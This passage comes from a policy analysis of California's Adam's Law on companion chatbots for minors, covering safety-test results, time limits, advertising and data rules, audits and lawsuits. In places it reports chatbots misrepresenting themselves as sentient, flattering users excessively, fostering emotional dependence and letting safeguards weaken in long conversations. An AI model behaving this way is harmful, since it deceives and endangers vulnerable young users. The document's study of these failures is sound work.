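Mock and colleagues then repeated the conversations with an added instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. When users turned down help, failures on emotional dependence now rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but when users pushed back, failures on diagnosis still rose by 9.9 points.

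A chatbot failed a test if it failed in any version of the same scenario, so the headline rates overstate how often a typical conversation would fail. Another AI model graded the conversations, after its ratings were compared with clinicians' ratings of 30 conversations. No real teenager took part, and no conversation went past 20 exchanges.

The longest conversation in *SAFE-Teen* had 20 exchanges. A girl who sends one message a minute gets through 60 in an hour, so the one-hour rule leaves more than enough time for the kind of weakening *SAFE-Teen* found. The rule also limits only her time, so a conversation can keep growing if she reopens it after each break. The model may then receive weeks of text without her exceeding the daily limit. A company that wants to prevent this should limit the length of the conversation or start a new one that keeps only the safety information. The law mentions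 limits on long conversations only as one possible guardrail on memory for users aged 16 and 17.

Nobody seems to have tested months of conversation with memory turned on, the combination that worried Maria Raine. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots through their ordinary interfaces, but acknowledges that its 20 turns were far fewer than many people have in one sitting and that it couldn't test the effect of memory.

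### What studies of heavy use have found

There is less research on how heavy use affects people than on what chatbots write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations of people who used chatbots intensively, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long on average as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

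Adam's Law restricts both kinds of reply, so it might also reduce the time children spend chatting. But the link is only a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk of love and stay longer.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week controlled trial of 981 adults by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

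People usually cite that last finding in favor of time limits, but it is the trial's weakest evidence for them. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how much to chat beyond a small daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial can't show what happens at two hours a day, let alone four.

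The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quoted scholars who wrote that companion chatbots often complement people's relationships and can help during stress or loss. The scholars also wrote that relying on chatbots may displace relationships with other people, particularly for young users who are still learning how relationships work.

The trial included no minors and tested no time limit, so California's two-hour limit is a guess, and no study here gives a reason to prefer it to one hour or three. The guess is defensible because a child who chats for four hours a day has less time for sleep, friends and homework, whatever the chatbot writes. Companies could improve on it by randomly assigning teenagers, with their parents' consent, to different daily limits for a few months and measuring their sleep, loneliness and time with friends. They should also ask whether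 the teenagers use other chatbots, since a limit could seem to work in one company's data when children had only switched to another company's chatbot.

### A study tool or a companion

TechNet objected that lawmakers had taken a "one-size-fits-all" approach. In its letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group accepted that fixed limits might be appropriate in some settings. But it said they were not appropriate for every product the law covers, and gave the example of a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. TechNet wanted each company to set limits based on its own risk assessment.

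The Tuesday in the table supports this objection, because the law counts an hour of guided chemistry the same as an hour with a chatbot posing as a boyfriend. Some students also need the chatbot more than others. Racquel Gibson, a math teacher in Miami quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), said that many students have nobody at home who can help when they get stuck. Parents who are too busy to help with homework may also be too busy to link an account, so the lock could do the most harm to the children who rely most on the chatbot for learning.

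An exemption for homework would be hard to apply, as Adam's case shows. A simpler solution would be for a company to offer a study tool that declines personal conversation. Such a tool probably falls outside the law, so it could have no time limit, and the girl could finish her essay there without using up her two hours.

Supporters of the bill replied that parents can't manage all this themselves. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that strict defaults help parents "who cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control." When Newsom announced the child safety laws in September, he said "parents can't compete" with engineers and algorithms, according to Lecher.

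The little evidence available on how many parents use such controls favors the supporters. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Any protection that depended on a linked account would not have covered the other 98%.

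California's defaults reverse this, because the limits stay on if parents do nothing. The share of families who link accounts will probably be higher than Snapchat's, since the limits give teenagers a reason to ask their parents to link. But if it is still near 2%, nearly every child will have the standard limits, and TechNet's complaint about schoolwork will matter much more than it would if most parents adjusted them.

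Since August 2026, ChatGPT has by default shown break reminders to users OpenAI believes are under 18. Teenagers or their parents can also choose Study Hours, during which the chatbot guides students through problems by default. OpenAI's announcement mentions no daily cap, so the two-hour limit may be the largest change teenage users notice in July 2027.

### Advertising and children's data

Children who confide in a chatbot give the company information that advertisers would pay for. Adam's Law prohibits companies from selling personal information they collect from children through a companion chatbot. Companies may use or share it only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety and security, obey the law or defend legal claims.

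Companies may not show children advertising based on their activity across other businesses' websites and apps. They also may not use "personal information about the child in a conversational chat" to target advertising at a child. That phrase could refer to information the child gives in a chat or to advertisements that appear in one.

A company may still choose an age-appropriate advertisement for a child based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. It must label the advertisement and can't use this information to build a profile. For example, if a boy says he needs running shoes, the chatbot may show him an advertisement for shoes, but the company can't record an interest in running in a profile of him. A girl who says she hates her skin hasn't expressed an interest in buying anything, so the company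 shouldn't use the remark to sell her a cream.

The law is less clear about training. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, asked lawmakers to bar companies from training models on children's conversations, but the final text doesn't mention training. A company could argue that it needs those conversations to "maintain" its chatbot, and a prosecutor could answer that a child who asks for help with geometry hasn't requested improvements to future models.

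## Risk assessments, audits, penalties and lawsuits

Under Adam's Law, a company must assess its own chatbot before release, and an outside auditor must later examine the company. Public prosecutors can sue over any violation, and families can sue over some. The last amendments, in August 2026, kept all of these measures but weakened most of them.

### The company's own risk assessment

From July 1, 2027, a company that allows child users must assess the risks to them before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance.

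Under the signed text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each of four covered harms and outline the company's methods. The company must cite the research it consulted and any public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run. It must also describe any child safety experts who helped design new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This is sensible because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it safer in other conversations.

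The company must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it identified. It must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to covered harms and how the company follows the law's other rules. The company can keep the assessment private.

The June draft was stricter. It required companies to do an assessment every year and to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and "empirical data from actual use." Without that last requirement, a company with millions of real conversations can now base its assessment on laboratory tests alone. This is the most important loss, because GPT-4o allegedly did much worse in longer conversations.

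The final wording has two other weaknesses. The June draft required measures against any child safety risk, but the law requires them only for risks "identified in the risk assessment," so a company that does a poor assessment has fewer risks to address. The law also sets no deadline for assessing chatbots already on the market on July 1, 2027, which apparently need no assessment until their next substantial modification. For ChatGPT that will probably come within months, but a small companion app that nobody updates could go much longer without an assessment.

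### "Severe" harm to a "reasonable child"

The law defines four covered harms, which a child's use of the chatbot must cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights
- discrimination that violates state or federal law

The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected only to the definition of psychological harm. In comments quoted in the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition called the definition "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" because children differ so much in development and resilience. The Children's Advocacy Institute had objected to the same definition because it left out harm that wasn't severe.

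"Reasonable child" presumably works like the "reasonable person" in other areas of law, so a company would ask how an ordinary child would be affected, not an unusually fragile one. But suicide and self-harm are physical harms, which need only be reasonably foreseeable, so a company can't leave them out of its assessment by arguing that only a vulnerable child would be at risk.

The definition matters more for harms such as emotional dependence or withdrawal from friends. A lonely or depressed child may be more likely to confide in a chatbot and also more easily hurt by it. A company that tests only for effects on an ordinary child could miss harm to the children who most need protection.

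The coalition was right that a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old can react very differently to the same reply. The June draft partly dealt with this by requiring companies to assess age groups separately, but lawmakers dropped that requirement and kept the definition. A careful company can still assess them separately, for example by simulating users of several ages and asking clinicians to judge the conversations.

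The definition's vagueness will hurt companies less than they feared. Under the August 17 draft, a family could have sued over a covered harm, so a court might have had to decide what counted as severe harm to a reasonable child. In the final law, the definition mainly determines what a company must assess, reduce and describe, and families' lawsuits use a different test.

### Which audit rules apply

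The law contains two versions of section 21814, on audits. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by January 1, 2027. Otherwise the first applies.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that it became law on September 9, 2026, the day before Adam's Law. It has no special effective date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws from 2026. The second version of the audit section therefore applies. The registry's main rules don't start until 2029, but that doesn't delay the law's effective date.

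Both versions set the same audit schedule. A company must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it releases the chatbot, whichever is later. After that it needs an audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that would increase the risk to children, according to the company's risk assessment. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots.

Until 2032, a company is exempt from audits if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was under $500 million. The exemption addresses the startups' complaint about cost, but it probably also covers many of the small companies that sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Exempt companies must still assess risks and follow the other rules.

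The first version of the section sets its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version leaves the auditor's conduct to AB 1405. Under that law, registered auditors can't evaluate their own work, and nobody conducting an audit can seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An auditing firm can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, much as the California Society of Certified Public Accountants had asked.

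AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the audit followed its rules, but not under penalty of perjury. The official summary printed with Adam's Law mentions perjury because it describes the version that won't apply.

AB 1405's independence rules bind registered auditors, but the state doesn't start issuing registration numbers until January 1, 2029, the day the first audits under Adam's Law are due. Most companies will therefore have finished their first audit before any auditor is registered. Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor," but the version that applies doesn't define "independent." Companies could make their first audits more credible by hiring firms that agree to follow AB 1405's rules early.

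### What the auditor checks and who sees the results

Under the August 17 draft, the auditor would have reported whether a company had "substantially complied" with the law. Under the final law, the auditor instead reports whether the company "has established and adhered to policies and practices" meant to comply with it. The auditor must describe the tests the company ran on its safety measures, but doesn't have to run any.

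Suppose a company's policy is to test 500 conversations about self-harm each month and fix every failure. An auditor can confirm that the company does this. But if all 500 conversations are short, the company could pass the audit with safeguards that fail after an hour of chatting. A good auditor would point this out. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to describe the limits of their work and, where appropriate, suggest ways to fix any deficiencies.

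TechNet argued that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. The last objection applies more to the final law than to the August 17 draft, because auditing policies does less for safety than testing the product. But an outside auditor can still catch a company that writes a good policy and ignores it. For example, if a company's software flags hundreds of messages about self-harm, the auditor can ask who reads them and what happens next.

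The company, not the auditor, writes the summary for the attorney general and must submit it within 30 business days of receiving the audit. One of the company's officers must confirm that the summary is accurate, though again not under penalty of perjury. The company must also post a more general summary on its website within 90 days.

The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause," and the company can redact trade secrets and private information. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. This arrangement is weak because the full report may contain the evidence that would give the attorney general cause to ask for it. The first sign of trouble will probably come from a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

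The 42 state attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 had wanted more. They asked for outside audits that regulators could review, and for independent researchers to be free to test chatbots before release and publish what they found without the company's approval.

### What prosecutors can seek

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue over any violation of Adam's Law without proving that a child was harmed. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. For one violation affecting 1,000 children, the maximum is:

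| Type of violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 1,000 × $5,000 | $5 million |
| Intentional | 1,000 × $15,000 | $15 million |

For a company that takes in $500 million a year, $5 million is 1% of annual revenue. The maximum penalty for a negligent violation affecting a million children would in theory be $5 billion, but a court can set a much lower penalty and almost certainly would.

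The law doesn't define "affected child." If a company fails to turn on the two-hour limit for 1,000 children, all of them are clearly affected. If it skips an audit, a prosecutor might argue that every child on the service was affected, while the company might argue that none were.

It is also unclear how courts will count violations. The August 17 draft treated each prohibited reply as a separate violation. Twenty excessively flattering replies to each of 1,000 children would have been 20,000 violations, with a maximum penalty of $100 million for negligence. The final law dropped this rule. Since a company now has to take "reasonable measures" against such replies, a court might well count one inadequate safeguard as one violation, however many replies it failed to prevent.

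Only the attorney general can ask for a court order requiring a company to change its conduct. Other prosecutors can seek penalties, but a district attorney who finds a dangerous chatbot may need the attorney general's help to get it fixed quickly.

### When a family can sue

A child who suffers "actual harm" from a violation can sue, as can a parent or guardian acting for the child, but only for violations of the duties in section 21812(d)(1) to (5).

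| Duty | Who can sue |
|---|---|
| Crisis response protocol | Families and prosecutors |
| Usage reminders and related safeguards | Families and prosecutors |
| Default settings and parental controls | Families and prosecutors |
| Notices that the chatbot is AI | Families and prosecutors |
| Measures against the fourteen kinds of reply | Families and prosecutors |
| Clear interface and a way to report incidents to the company | Prosecutors only |
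| Age checks | Prosecutors only |
| Risk assessment and safety policy | Prosecutors only |
| Notices and records after a child is hurt | Prosecutors only |
| Advertising and data rules | Prosecutors only |
| Audits | Prosecutors only |

Families can therefore sue over breaches of the duties closest to Adam's case, but not over some failures that would make a case hard to prove. For example, if a company deletes conversations it should have kept after a child's serious self-harm, the family can't sue over the deletion under Adam's Law.

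The family must show that the violation caused the harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress." California courts already use that term in negligence cases for distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. A parent who learns that a chatbot flattered her daughter excessively for a month would have no claim unless the flattery caused one of these harms.

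A family that wins can recover its actual losses and legal fees, and can ask for a court order. Few families could afford to sue a large technology company if they couldn't recover their fees. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law sets no minimum award.

The section doesn't mention children who have died. Parents could probably still bring their child's own claim, but they would need a wrongful death claim under older law to recover for their own losses. The Raines' suit also relies on that older law.

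Adam's Law leaves those older claims in place and could make some of them easier to win. In a negligence case, California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent. A family might invoke this presumption if a company had no crisis protocol, although the company would probably argue that lawmakers meant to limit families to the remedies in the new law.

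Lawmakers barred private plaintiffs from using a violation of Adam's Law as the basis for a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Such claims might have let families enforce duties that only prosecutors can enforce under Adam's Law.

### What changed in August

The drafts in CalMatters show that the bill became tougher in several ways between June 25 and August 17. The August 28 amendments then removed most of those additions, along with some older provisions. The final column shows the August 28 draft, which Newsom signed into law.

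| Provision | June 25 | August 17 | August 28 and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | None | Chatbot must not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor | None |
| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and families | For families only | None listed |
| Families' right to sue | Any violation that causes actual harm | Any violation that causes a covered harm | Five groups of duties, with limits on financial and emotional claims |
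| First audit | 180 days after state rules, which were due by January 2028 | By July 1, 2027 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Later audits | Every year | Every two years, and before any substantial modification | Every two years, and before modifications that increase risk |
| Attorney general receives | Full report | Full report | Company's summary, with the full report only for cause |
| Public receives | Attorney general's yearly overview | Full report with redactions | Company's general summary |

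Punitive damages punish a defendant for especially bad conduct and are added to the victim's compensation. Business groups had complained that prosecutors could seek them without showing harm. That was a fair objection, because prosecutors could already seek civil penalties. The argument for removing families' punitive damages was weaker, because a very large company may find it cheaper to pay one family's actual losses than to redesign a popular product. Families can still seek punitive damages under older law if they can prove malice, oppression or fraud.

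The general duty of care might have mattered more. It would have let a family sue over dangerous conduct that isn't on the list of prohibited replies. If a chatbot had spent months agreeing with a boy that everyone at school hated him, his parents could have argued that this posed an unreasonable risk of severe psychological harm. Now they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and persuade a court that the company owed him a duty of care. Companies got a list of rules that their engineers can test against, which is an advantage over a broad duty whose meaning might become clear only after years of lawsuits.

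Some of the changes to audits were reasonable. The August 17 draft would have required a first audit by the day most of the duties began, when there would have been almost nothing to audit. Oakland Privacy, a privacy group that wanted a stronger bill, had recommended audits every two years instead of every year. Neither point justifies hiding the full report from the public. The August 17 draft already let companies redact trade secrets and users' personal information.

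Lawmakers may have cut the attorney general's yearly overview for budget reasons. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that the overview would bring "major costs annually." Lawmakers dropped it on August 17, when they still planned to publish the audit reports. Eleven days later they dropped that plan too, without restoring the overview. They also removed researchers' access to anonymized audit data and the attorney general's power to write regulations under the law. Without those regulations, courts will have to settle most of the law's vague terms.

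Whoever asked for these changes, they gave the industry audits that come later and are more private, a smaller risk of very large awards, and protection from lawsuits over violations of much of the law. Families kept the right to sue over the chatbot's conduct, to have their legal fees paid if they win, and to bring all their claims under older law. For a family like the Raines, the older claims are probably still worth more than the new one. The new right to sue may be more useful to a child who was seriously hurt but survived, especially if the company ignored a specific rule.

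Maria Raine had also asked for a public system of incident reports. The attorney general must set one up by January 1, 2028, and companies must accept reports from outsiders starting in July 2027. But the August 28 amendments removed a requirement that companies let people read summaries of confirmed incidents.

### The timetable and a six-month gap

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect; age checks appear to begin; SB 243's special rules for known minors end |
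| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, default settings, reply rules, and advertising and data rules begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Attorney general's complaint system due; companies' first tests of their safety features with children and parents due |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits due; AI auditors must register |
| January 1, 2032 | Audit exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue ends |

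The first two rows show what looks like a drafting mistake. Section 1 of Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for users a company knows are minors. It has no delayed start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement rules in section 21812 don't begin until July 1, which leaves a six-month gap.

During that time, SB 243's break reminders, AI notices and limits on sexually explicit content for known minors will lapse without a replacement. The signed text contains both the old rules and their replacements, and nothing in it suggests that lawmakers wanted to protect children less for half a year. They probably meant to remove the overlap TechNet had complained about, but gave the deletion and the replacement different dates.

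Children will keep some protection. SB 243's suicide protocol and general disclosure rule stay in force, and people injured by violations of either can still sue. Other laws on child sexual abuse material still apply. Companies that already have break reminders and filters have little reason to turn them off in January and restore them in July.

Another Padilla bill, SB 300, would have amended the same section of SB 243, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). Lawmakers might have used it to fix the dates, but GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows that it went to the inactive file on August 30, a day before the session ended. The new Legislature could still close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1119 passed with far more than that.
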